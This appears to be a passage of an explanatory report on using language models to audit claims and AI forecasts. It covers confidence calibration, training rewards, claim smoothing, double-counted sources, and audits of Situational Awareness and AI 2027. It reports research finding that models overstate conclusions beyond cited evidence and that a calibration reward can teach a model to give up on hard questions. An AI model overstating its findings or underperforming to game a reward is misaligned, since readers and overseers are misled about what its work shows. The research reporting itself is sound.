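Search raised confidence in wrong answers, while code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference. Faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and text that shares words with the question can pass for evidence. This explanation is sensible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the search questions were trivia and the code questions were mathematics. Telling the untrained model to use code also made it worse at mathematics (accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63%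 to 49%), and some of its lower confidence may reflect code that kept failing. Every figure in the table still shows at least 86% confidence in wrong answers.

Yang got a different result with a larger and newer model, GPT-5.4, which checked 95 short claims with and without search. Calibration error was 0.022 without search and 0.010 with it, so any effect of search was a slight improvement. But the model got 92 claims right without search and 93 with it, and claims that easy leave almost no room for overconfidence. It is still unknown whether search inflates current models' confidence on hard claims. For an audit, the safest reading of Xuan's result is that a confidence figure may be high after a search partly because the search returned something.

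### Training models to state honest figures

The most direct remedy is to reward a model during training for accurate confidence. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, gave a model a reward of $2p-p^2$ for a right answer stated with confidence $p$, and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If the model's real chance of being right is $q$, its expected reward is

$$q(2p-p^2)-(1-q)p^2=2pq-p^2,$$

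which is highest when $p=q$. A model with a 70% chance of being right expects 0.49 if it states 70%, and only 0.40 if it states 100%.

Training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and its Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Guo's team classed 89% of the model's errors as strongly overconfident before training and 4% afterwards.

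However, the reward gives nothing for any answer at zero confidence, right or wrong, so a model can learn to give up on hard questions instead of attempting them. Xuan and colleagues tested an algebraically equivalent reward. On Natural Questions, their smallest model's calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy also fell, from 43% to 22%. When they changed the reward so that any right answer earned more than any wrong one, accuracy recovered to 46%, with a calibration error of 0.30. A larger model's accuracy on the same questions improved under the original reward, so the side effect is hard to predict.

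Xu and colleagues trained models with a reward that rises in proportion to the stated confidence when the answer is good and falls in proportion when it is bad. They applied it to the confidence stated after the last search as well as the confidence stated after the answer. In a 7-billion-parameter model, calibration error fell from 0.518 to 0.178 and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.71, with accuracy unchanged at about 37%. However, a model maximizes this reward by giving the highest confidence allowed when its answer is more likely good than bad, and the lowest when the reverse is true, which is presumably why the team had to limit confidence to between 0.1 and 0.9. Confidence figures from a model trained this way should be more useful for identifying which answers to doubt than for estimating the exact odds that an answer is good.

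*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another obstacle. Models initially use only a few confidence values, and they continue to do so through this kind of training because they seldom produce others. Fine-tuning the model on more varied figures beforehand improved the results of all five training methods tested.

Most people who run audits can't use these methods, because they rent a closed model and have to work with the confidence figures it gives. The published gains also come mostly from small models answering short questions, but they do show that developers could reduce the overconfidence.

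### Rescaling against known answers

Someone who can't retrain a model can still correct its confidence figures. If verdicts stated at 90% confidence were right 70% of the time on claims with known answers, future verdicts stated at 90% should be treated as 70% likely to be right. With only 50 such verdicts, the correction is rough, since 35 right out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 81%.

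More refined versions fit a curve. Temperature scaling divides the model's internal scores by a single constant, and Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two. Both normally keep the answers in the same order, so they can correct the probabilities but can't improve the ranking. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) used Platt scaling to get a small Llama model's calibration error on trivia down to 0.013, which is almost perfect. Its AUROC was 0.495, so the confidence figures were no better than a coin toss at telling right answers from wrong ones.

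Xu and colleagues found that temperature scaling gave the lowest average calibration error of any method they tried, 0.151, with an AUROC of 0.54. Its Brier score was between 0.23 and 0.25 on all eight benchmarks, though the model's accuracy ranged from 11% to 63%. A constant confidence of 50% scores exactly 0.25 at any accuracy, so the scaling seems to have moved nearly every figure close to 50%. Averaging over several benchmarks can make this look like good calibration.

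The known answers must also come from material similar to what is being audited. Abbasli and colleagues broke answers into single claims, rated each claim, and rescaled the ratings. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, this produced a calibration error of 0.006 on trivia. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, the error was 0.412, far worse than the 0.118 from plain temperature scaling. GPT-4o had learned some of the misconceptions and gave them high confidence ratings. Essays on AI strategy probably contain widely repeated errors too, and a correction fitted on easy factual claims would leave the confidence in those errors much too high.

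### Agreement across repeated runs

A confidence figure can also come from how often a model repeats a claim, rather than from the model's own rating. If the model makes the same claim in nine of ten separate answers, its confidence in that claim is 90%. Abbasli and colleagues combine this frequency with the model's own rating, in proportions tuned for each model. GPT-4o's excellent trivia score came from frequency alone. On the misconceptions, frequency alone did badly for the three small open models, with calibration errors between 0.38 and 0.51. Repeated runs reveal when a model is guessing, because guesses vary, but they don't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

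Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, use a cleverer test of stability. Their method combines two scores for each claim:

- **Certainty** is the gap between the probabilities that the model gives to "true" and "false" as its next word.
- **Consistency** comes from asking the model to explain the claim on the assumption that it is true, and again on the assumption that it is false. Another model then measures how much the explanations contradict each other.

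A well-informed model will say that Australia's capital is Canberra whether it is told to assume that Sydney is the capital or that it isn't, so its explanations agree. A poorly informed model will argue for whichever assumption it was given. Wang and colleagues combine the certainty and consistency scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. For example, a certainty of 0.9 with a consistency of 0.3 gives only 0.45.

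On scientific claims, this cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error to 0.129, from 0.235 for its stated confidence. On claims that require combining several facts, GPT-4o-mini's fell from 0.394 to 0.208. These are worthwhile improvements from a poor starting point. The method needs access to word probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and it rates a claim before any search. Wang and colleagues use it mainly to decide how hard to search. The model answers from memory if a claim scores high on both counts and investigates at length if it scores low on both. This saves money but is risky when auditing a recent forecast, because a model can be certain and consistent about something that recently stopped being true.

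### Leaving doubtful claims undecided

The last remedy is to let the checker withhold a verdict. Yang's system, which also ran on GPT-5.4, could search the web and academic papers, run code, and return "uncertain". It left six of the 95 claims undecided and was right on 97.8% of the rest, which Yang presents as a good tradeoff.

The system gave verdicts on 89 of the 95 claims and got two wrong. Plain search with the same model gave verdicts on all 95 and also got two wrong. On this evidence, abstaining left six claims for a person to check and didn't reduce the number of errors. The claims were probably too easy for a fair test, since a checker that is nearly always right has few mistakes to avoid by abstaining. Abstaining should help more on strategy writing, where more claims are hard to settle.

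Yang's system also had a higher calibration error than plain search, 0.051 against 0.010, but much of this may be an artefact of the scoring, which counts every "uncertain" verdict as wrong and still compares it with the stated confidence. A checker that reports 90% confidence that the evidence is inconclusive therefore takes a large penalty, even if the evidence really is inconclusive. Comparing calibration figures for two audit tools requires knowing how each figure treats undecided claims.

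Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a special marker as it worked, whenever its reasoning looked unreliable. A second component used these markers to decide which answers needed a search. It picked out 15% of the wrong answers before training and 88% afterwards, and about 83% of the answers it picked were wrong. The markers are more useful to a reviewer than a single confidence figure at the end because they show which steps to check.

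*Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) describes a filter with a statistical guarantee. It drops doubtful claims from an answer until the chance that any wrong claim remains is below a chosen limit. It sets the cut-off using answers whose claims people have already checked. The method met all six of its targets. With a limit of 5%, for instance, 95.4% of the filtered answers contained no wrong claims. But the best way of scoring the claims, which averaged the agreement among three models, kept only 3.1% of the supported ones, and many answers met the guarantee only because they had no claims left. A filter that strict would keep about eight claims from a report with 270 sound ones.

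## From separate verdicts to an overall conclusion

An audit can get every verdict right and still reach a wrong overall conclusion, because true statements can together create a false impression. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about a couple's fight and break-up. If John had decided to leave Marilyn before the fight, the sentence can fit the facts but mislead readers, who will assume that the fight caused the break-up. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) presents a benchmark of such texts, in which each claim about a book or TV episode is correct but the claims together give a false account.

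Strategy essays depend heavily on causal links between claims. An essay may state that spending on chips doubled and that models then became much better at coding, and forecast that more spending will bring further gains. Both statements can be true even if the improvement came mostly from better training methods, but the forecast would then have lost its basis. Splitting the text into claims tends to drop the causal link. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered that would guarantee splitting a claim preserves its truth.

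### Smoothing

The most direct measurement of overstated conclusions comes from deep-research reports rather than audits. An audit's summary is similar, since a model reads a lot of evidence and writes a few sentences about what it shows. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (October 2026) call a claim smoothed if it is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence, some of that evidence supports at least part of it, and the conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

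In one example, a report concluded that three techniques for running AI models more efficiently would together keep very large models fast. The cited papers showed that each technique can improve efficiency in particular settings, but none tested all three together, and each technique can also add overhead. An audit that checked each technique separately would have found support for all three.

Their measuring tool, SmoothScore, first extracts a report's main conclusions, typically four to eight, with their hedges and stated scope. It then runs two searches through every document the report cites. The supporting search collects passages that back a conclusion, and the sceptical search collects passages that contradict or limit it, along with successes of rival approaches. A model then groups the passages from both searches by subject. For example, one report favoured image generators that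 work like language models over those based on diffusion, an older technique. Under the heading of performance, SmoothScore grouped two results for the same model, Emu3, which beat a diffusion model in human ratings but scored lower on an automatic benchmark.

Finally, a judge model scores the claim by the smallest change that would make it fit the evidence:

| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
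| 2 | add a caveat, leaving the takeaway much as it was |
| 3 | change something important, such as the scope or confidence, but keep the direction |
| 4 | narrow or rebalance the whole conclusion |
| 5 | replace the conclusion |

This is better than counting passages on each side. One report forecast that a form of reinforcement learning would become a mainstream part of training reasoning models. The searches found 61 supporting passages and 77 sceptical ones, but the claim scored 2. The training method can still become mainstream even though it has real limits and strong rivals.

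Singha Roy and colleagues ran seven systems on 125 questions from four datasets: ResearcherBench (65 questions about AI research), ScholarQA-CS2 (25), DeepResearch Bench II (18) and ResearchRubrics (17). They treat a score of 3 or more as a material overstatement. The results on ResearcherBench were:

| System | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 with web search | 27.4% | 2.3% |
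| GPT Luna 5.6 with web search | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open model) | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open model) | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

At least 22% of claims were materially overstated for every system on every dataset. The problem persists in Opus 5.5, a current model. But most of the overstated claims scored 3, meaning that restoring a missing qualification would make the conclusion defensible.

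The percentages are less reliable than they look. GPT-5 scored the claims, and two of the researchers scored 73 of them by hand without knowing which system had written them. GPT-5 gave the same score as the first researcher on 56% of these claims and came within one point on 93%, nearly matching the two researchers' agreement with each other (58% and 96%). However, the first researcher gave a 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 had scored at 3 or more. If the same held for every system, the share of Gemini's claims scoring 3 or more would fall from 93% to about 58%, or at most a few points higher.

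The 73 claims also came from only three systems (Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini), so the check didn't cover Opus or Sol. Two other models judged the same claims. They gave higher scores than GPT-5 but ranked the three systems in the same order as the first person did. All three AI judges scored Gemini 1.3 to 1.5 points above Luna, while the person scored it 0.75 points above. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the differences.

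### Reading the documents

Part of the explanation is that the systems rarely open the pages they cite. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and otherwise worked from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Sonnet 5 fetched 2% of its cited pages, though its search tool may have shown it more text than appears in the logs. A paper's caveats are often deep in the body, so snippets miss them.

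Singha Roy and colleagues tested this by having both models write their reports again for 61 of the questions. In some runs the models received the full text of the documents they had originally cited, with search switched off. In some they also received instructions to state the conditions behind each result, to report disagreements between sources, and not to build separate findings into a stronger conclusion. These are the shares of claims that scored 3 or more:

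| What the model was given | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| web search | 29% | 61% |
| web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| full documents | 23% | 51% |
| full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The instructions resemble the scoring rubric, so some of the gain may come from the models writing to satisfy it. Still, the combination more than halved the overstatements in both models, and anyone who runs an audit can use the same combination.

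*ConflictScore* (2026), which describes a measure of how well answers acknowledge conflicting evidence, warns that models given all the documents at once tend to merge or overlook contradictory details. A sorted list of passages for and against each claim may work better. Sonnet 5's marks on a separate, expert-written rubric rose by 12.0 points when it revised its reports using the passages SmoothScore had collected, and by 9.7 points when it used the full documents, which were five times as long.

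SmoothScore's main limit is that it examines only the documents a report cites. If the search behind a report missed the best counter-evidence, a one-sided conclusion can score a perfect 1, as could many of the one-sided answers that DeepTRACE counted. The limit may also inflate the scores of systems that cite few documents. On ResearcherBench, Luna and Sol cited fewer than ten documents per report, while Gemini cited 39, which gave the sceptical search far more to examine. Within any one system, though, reports with more documents scored hardly any worse.

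Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured how much the search itself can shift a conclusion. They took 200 questions from medical reviews, with 3,169 candidate studies in total, and gave two fairly small models four rounds of searching per question. They changed only the order of the studies. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average direction of the evidence the models read moved by 0.24 when supporting studies came first instead of opposing ones.

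Xiao and colleagues' proposed correction reduced this shift by 39%, but it requires a log of how likely the system was to open each document. Users of commercial products don't have that log, but they can at least run a second search with the opposite aim.

### Chains and alternatives

Suppose that an audit avoids all these faults and gives a sound probability for each claim. A summary can still go wrong by averaging them. Take a forecast with six steps, five with a probability of 0.95 and one with 0.3. The average is

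$$\frac{5\times 0.95+0.3}{6}\approx 0.84.$$

But if the forecast needs all six steps, and the steps are independent, its probability is

$$0.95^5\times 0.3\approx 0.23.$$

Now suppose that any one of the same six claims would be enough to establish the conclusion. The conclusion fails only if all six fail, which has a probability of $0.05^5\times 0.7$, or about one in five million. The weak claim hardly matters here, although it determined the result in the first case.

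| How the conclusion uses the six claims | If they are independent | Whatever their dependence |
|---|---|---|
| it needs all of them | 23% | 5% to 30% |
| any one is enough | over 99.99% | 95% to 100% |

The last column shows how much dependence between the steps could change the answer. A chain cannot be more probable than its least probable step, here 30%, however strongly the steps are correlated.

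Multiplying can also make an argument look too weak. The correct factor for each step is its probability given that the earlier steps hold, and an audit that checks claims separately doesn't provide this. For example, if AI systems have already automated most programming at a lab, the next step towards automated research becomes more likely. The error grows when claims are split finely. Ten figures from one dataset, each with a probability of 0.95, multiply to 60%, but if they are all right or all wrong depending on the dataset, the true figure is close to 95%. And if the conclusion could also come true by a route that the essay never mentions, it is more likely than the 23% calculated for this argument.

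When any one of several reasons is enough to support a conclusion, positive dependence between them makes the conclusion less likely, whereas it makes a conclusion that needs all of them more likely. For example, if three such reasons each have a 30% chance of being true and are independent, the chance that at least one is true is 66%. If all three rest on the same survey, so that they are true or false together, the chance is only 30%.

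### Three articles and one press release

The same thing happens with the evidence for a single claim. Suppose an audit marks a claim about a company's chip order as supported and links to three news articles. If the number in all three came from the company's press release, the claim has only one source, the company itself, which has an interest in the answer.

There is a standard formula for what such reports are worth, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, take as their starting point. If the errors of $k$ reports are normally distributed with equal variance, and each pair has correlation $\rho$, together they are worth

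$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent reports. For reports that simply say yes or no, Shao and colleagues calculated slightly lower exact values. The table applies them to three reports that agree, each of which would be right 65% of the time by itself, about a claim that started at 50%.

| Correlation between the reports | Worth in independent reports | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
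| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% |

Three articles that only repeat the press release belong in the bottom row, but they would belong in a higher row if each reporter had also called a different supplier.

Copied news stories are common. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the matched articles were agency stories or were shared between papers with the same owner. The true share is higher because the method misses reworded copies.

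They then gave four models false claims about invented people, backed by either one report or three identical reports from different outlets. With three reports instead of one, acceptance rose from 21% to 90% for phi4 and from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2, both small models. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report. Identical copies had less effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro (its rise from 64% to 76% could be chance), but it accepted every claim after three reports in different words. This fits with *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports that most models discount exact repetition. Press coverage is usually reworded, so discounting exact repetition doesn't protect against it.

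These models are old or small, and nobody can check a claim about an invented person any other way. Newer models do much better when the prompt states how the reports depend on each other. When Shao and colleagues told models exactly how strongly the reports were linked, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted them almost perfectly, but the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 still treated three fully dependent reports as worth 2.9 independent ones. A blanket instruction to count each source once made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, so it is better to tell the checker which reports share an origin than to impose a rule.

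In a real audit, the model isn't told how correlated the pieces of evidence are, and it may recognise that two of them share an origin without allowing for this when it weighs them. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 which of two medical papers came from a new trial and which reanalysed a trial already in evidence. It answered correctly every time on three topics, but when asked separately to weigh the evidence, it counted the reanalysis as independent confirmation every time. On two further topics it made this error in four runs out of five, and telling it to group papers by trial removed the error. Two smaller models did not follow the same instruction. Five topics is a small sample, but the situation is familiar in AI, where one benchmark result can appear in a developer's blog post, model card and research paper.

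This problem also does not steadily diminish in newer models. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) varied whether conflicting reports rested on separate evidence. This moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and those of the newer GPT-6 Sol by less than one point. GPT-6 Sol followed each source's track record so completely that independence may have had little room to affect its choices.

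Software can identify some articles that share a source. The text matching that Metales and colleagues used caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 rewrites by language models. A second test, which flagged articles with few new names, numbers or quotations, caught between 81% and 91% of those rewrites. It caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on the same agency story or press release, because journalists add their own details. For the chip order, someone has to open the articles and trace the number back to its source.

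Readers are unlikely to make the correction themselves. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, a 2019 psychology paper, people were as confident in a conclusion from one repeated source as in one from several independent sources, though later experiments by other researchers have had mixed results. A scorecard that cites earlier audits can lead readers to make the same mistake.

### What the summary should report

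Suppose an audit finds that 46 of 50 claims are supported, and its summary reads "92% of claims supported". Six of the 50 claims are decisive, meaning that the conclusion would change if one of them failed. If the four failures were distributed at random, there would be a 41% chance that at least one was a decisive claim. The real chance is probably higher, because names and dates are easier to get right than the premises of a forecast.

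Even if all six claims passed, the audit wouldn't settle whether the conclusion is right. If each claim has a 2.4% chance of being false, like the passed claims in the earlier 200-claim essay, and errors are independent, the chance that at least one is false is about 14%. The 92% figure also includes three claims from one press release as three successes, and it would be the same if the audit had never looked for contrary evidence.

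A useful summary names the decisive claims and gives the verdict on each. It states whether the conclusion needs all of them or only some, and which of them share a source or an assumption. It also describes the strongest evidence against the conclusion, and how the audit searched for it. For an imaginary forecast about AI chips, that might read:

The forecast depends on six claims, and five have good support from separate sources. The sixth, that orders will double again next year, rests on three articles that all repeat one press release. A search for contrary evidence found a filing in which a supplier expects much slower growth. If the supplier is right, the forecast date is too early.

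The other 44 verdicts can go in an appendix.

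## Auditing forecasts and strategic arguments

Essays on AI strategy mix claims that a search can settle with ones it can't, often in the same sentence. A label such as "supported" means something different for each kind, so it helps to sort the claims before reading the verdicts.

| Type of claim | Example | What "supported" can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Past fact | Open models are six months behind the best closed ones. | Records or measurements agree, as of a stated date. |
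| Causal claim | Secrecy about algorithms keeps rivals behind. | The evidence makes other explanations unlikely. |
| Dated prediction | AI revenue will reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. | Before the date, the event looks likely. After it, the event happened. |
| Conceptual premise | An AI that can do an AI researcher's job has general intelligence. | The idea is clear, and the author uses it the same way throughout. |
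| Recommendation | The US government should run its own project to build such an AI. | The facts behind it hold, and it serves the author's aims better than the alternatives. |

Searching for sources works well only for claims about past facts. A causal claim needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and a source showing that two things happened together doesn't provide one. An auditor who labels a prediction "on track" before its date arrives is making a new forecast. A definition can be popular enough to appear in five sources and still not suit the argument. Two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about a recommendation because they want different things.

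### One argument, step by step

Take this argument:

> Open models trail the best closed models by only a few months. Securing the weights of closed models therefore gains little time, so security should be a lower priority.

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model, and developers of open models publish theirs. The argument is a blunter version of one in a June 2026 scorecard of *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that the United States should lock down weights and algorithmic secrets. The scorecard's author replied that if rivals can download a nearly equal model months later, a lockdown only delays them.

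The argument states three claims, but it needs six:

| Step | Type | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open models trail released closed models by three to six months. | past fact | test scores for both on a stated date |
| 2. The gap will stay that short. | dated prediction | nothing yet; a forecaster can give a probability |
| 3. Rivals who can't steal weights will be no further behind than that. | causal claim | evidence about how rivals keep up |
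| 4. A lead of a few months is worth little. | conceptual premise | a view of what the lead is for and how fast AI improves |
| 5. Security prevents little else that matters. | causal claim | an assessment of sabotage, crime and other threats |
| 6. Security deserves a lower priority. | recommendation | its costs and benefits compared with other uses of the money |

A checker should handle step 1 well, but it could still use the wrong baseline. The scorecard's three to six months is the lag behind released models, and a thief would want the best model inside the company. If that model is four months ahead of any released model, the relevant gap is seven to ten months.

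Step 3 is the weakest. Open models may be close behind partly because their developers train them on closed models' answers, a practice called distillation. Securing weights doesn't prevent distillation, so if distillation explains the small gap, that supports step 3. But if rivals keep up partly through leaked research secrets, better security would widen the gap. Measuring the gap can't show which explanation is right.

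Step 4 depends on the speed of progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, so a six-month lead contains about as much progress as ten months used to. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also think that if a company soon trains an AI that can replace its best researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. Anyone who accepts both claims will think a few months matter a great deal. The argument is stronger for someone who mainly fears that terrorists will eventually get today's capabilities, since an open model would give them those capabilities anyway.

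An audit of the stated claims would probably mark step 1 as supported and leave readers thinking that the evidence supported the conclusion. A better verdict would be that the claimed gap between released models is about right, but the conclusion also depends on steps 2 to 5, for which the argument gives no evidence.

### Two audits of *Situational Awareness*

In March 2026 Jamie Harris had Claude check each of the main claims of *Situational Awareness* against the best evidence then available. Google's Gemini criticised the results in two rounds. Harris wrote the prompts, chose the framing and worked on the presentation, but described the substantive analysis as Claude's. The June scorecard grades eight predictions. Its author also used Claude for much of the research and drafting, but reviewed the sources and took responsibility for the grades.

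The two audits differ on which of Aschenbrenner's predictions missed most clearly. Harris's audit chose revenue. It gave the prediction as a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $100 billion by mid-2026, while the most generous estimate for March was $60 billion. The June scorecard also had revenue behind schedule but did not grade it. The only prediction it graded "wrong" was that open models would fade. Its reason was that DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were only months behind the best closed models.

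That grade depends on what "fade" means. If it means that the very best models stay closed, Aschenbrenner was right. The scorecard's author chose the broader meaning that a careful reader in 2024 would have understood, and admitted that this choice affected the grade. The author also said that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reopen the question. This openness made the verdict easy to challenge. One reader argued that open models were far behind and that investors clearly expected closed models to keep an advantage. The author conceded that even if an open model keeps up, closed models may still have a lasting advantage.

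Readers of Harris's audit found other problems. One thought the rating was too harsh for a prediction that was off by less than a factor of two with months still to go, and Harris softened the wording. Another disputed the figure for Anthropic's revenue. A third objected that the essay's case rests on an arms race between the United States and China, which the audit had barely examined. Harris agreed and added a section on it. Even if every verdict in the first version had been correct, the audit would have neglected a decisive claim.

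The June scorecard and Harris's audit are not independent. The scorecard took its $60 billion figure from Harris's audit, along with the observation that progress hadn't felt like the shocking leap Aschenbrenner described. It relied on a 2025 audit by Nathan Delisle for the growth of computing power. Claude also did much of the work on both the scorecard and Harris's audit, so they may share a mistake where they agree.

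The tally depends heavily on which predictions an auditor picks. The June scorecard rated three predictions as on track, one as wrong and four as undecided. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the most prominent public predictions, and by September only one of its five settled forecasts had come true. One of the misses was Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts by superforecasters, researchers and the public with 18 months of results and found that nearly all had underestimated progress. These findings are compatible because a list of bold public predictions will contain more overestimates than a survey.

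### What happened to the revenue miss

The June scorecard, using reports from the spring, put Anthropic's revenue run rate at $19–20 billion. Fortune (2026) reported the same month that it had reached $47 billion in May, and Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) put it above $65 billion by mid-August. OpenAI's was over $40 billion, though Fortune (2026) warned that the two companies may calculate it differently. Todd, citing the research group Epoch AI, puts their combined run rate at $100 billion by July.

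A regulatory filing is a better source than a reported run rate. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of a planned share sale, shows revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). Fortune had reported $4.73 billion for the first quarter, which leaves about $11.6 billion for the second. That is about $46 billion a year, so the May run rate of $47 billion looks right.

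The verdict on Aschenbrenner's revenue prediction depends on whether it covers one company or the whole industry, and neither audit's summary of it makes that clear. In the essay, Aschenbrenner asks when a single big technology company will earn $100 billion a year from AI, and he calls the mid-2026 date a naive extrapolation. On that reading the prediction probably failed, since Anthropic had reached less than half the target in May. But Harris's audit seems to have compared the target with the industry's total revenue, and by that standard its "clearest miss" came true almost on time.

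The March verdict recorded a miss too early, though it was reasonable at the time to forecast that revenue would fall short. Epoch AI found that the combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion during 2025. The same growth rate would have brought it to only about $67 billion by mid-2026. Forecasters had already made a bigger mistake in the same direction. In a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected rapid AI progress, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion.

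Anthropic also makes Claude, and a model may judge claims about its own developer differently. There seems to be no direct test of this. A good one would give models invented claims with evidence attached, change only the company's name, and compare the verdicts. The June scorecard's outdated figure made Anthropic look smaller than it was, which is the opposite of favouritism, but a single error is weak evidence. Harris used another developer's model, Gemini, as a critic, but Google competes with Anthropic and so isn't neutral either.

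### How people checked AI 2027

People have scrutinized AI 2027 more closely, starting with its authors. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened. It gave each number a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. Revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, were well behind. The scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

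The AI Futures Project put progress at 58–66% of the pace predicted in AI 2027, depending on how it averaged within and across categories. Treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated. This is a sensible reason, but the choice matters a lot. In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Those events would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029 at 65% of the pace, and between mid-2027 and mid-2028 at 84%.

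The authors also knew that the curve on their published graph contained an error, which an outside auditor could easily have missed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. Progress on this measure was at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' model but only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, so an audit of the graph would have graded the same progress as badly behind.

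The authors rated the scenario's descriptions more favorably than its numbers and found most of the descriptions on pace. They also recorded some misses. For example, the scenario's leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they estimated the real lead at zero to two months.

Another critic complained that AI 2027 misrepresents its sources. The scenario describes a training method in which a model gets extra time or help to produce better answers, and a new model is then trained to give those answers directly. In the scenario, this method brings large gains in general ability in 2027. A sentence about earlier "minor successes" in general intelligence links to a paper that tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and left complex real-world tasks to future work.

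The critic's complaint about that citation is fair, and the support test described earlier should catch this kind of fault. But the critic also treated the paper's limits as evidence against the prediction. No existing paper can show what a method will do in 2027, so replacing the citation would not make the forecast stronger or weaker. This one example is also not enough to support the critic's wider claim that such faults run throughout AI 2027.

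### A fault that checking facts would miss

A computational physicist who writes as titotal found a deeper problem in the supplement that forecasts when AI will outperform human programmers. One of its methods starts with the 15-minute tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time in early 2025, then doubles that length until it reaches a target. In one version, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for $n$ doublings is

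$$4.5\times\frac{1-0.9^n}{0.1}=45\,(1-0.9^n)\ \text{months}.$$

The doublings can never take more than 45 months in total, however many the forecast needs, so the forecast hardly depends on how capable AI is today. Suppose the target is a task of 20,000 hours, or about ten working years. Starting from 15 minutes, AI reaches the target after 16 doublings, which take about 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, it would need 36 more doublings, but they would add only eight months.

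A Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond start in the full simulation, which also includes slower curves. The most likely date for a superhuman programmer was still mid-2026, though the median was 2035.

An evidence audit would probably have passed the inputs. The 15 minutes came from METR's data, and 4.5 months lies between METR's doubling times for recent progress (3.5 months) and for the longer run (seven months). The fault was in how the model combined them, and someone had to run the model with an absurd number to find it. titotal also objected that the 10% was a fixed guess with no allowance for uncertainty.

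The supplement cited companies' recent shift to releasing models sooner after training as a reason to expect faster growth. But that shift makes recent progress look faster than it was, so the forecast should have been adjusted toward slower growth. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

The critique has limits. titotal accepted that the curve might work as an approximation over a short period. The forecasters gave the curve a weight of only about 40% and preferred another method, which titotal criticised separately.

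Almost none of AI 2027's hundreds of reviewers seem to have looked at the timelines supplement. A team member said nobody raised titotal's objections, and that the supplement had received perhaps 5% as much effort as the scenario. A document's reputation for careful review may therefore be weak evidence about the part an auditor is checking.

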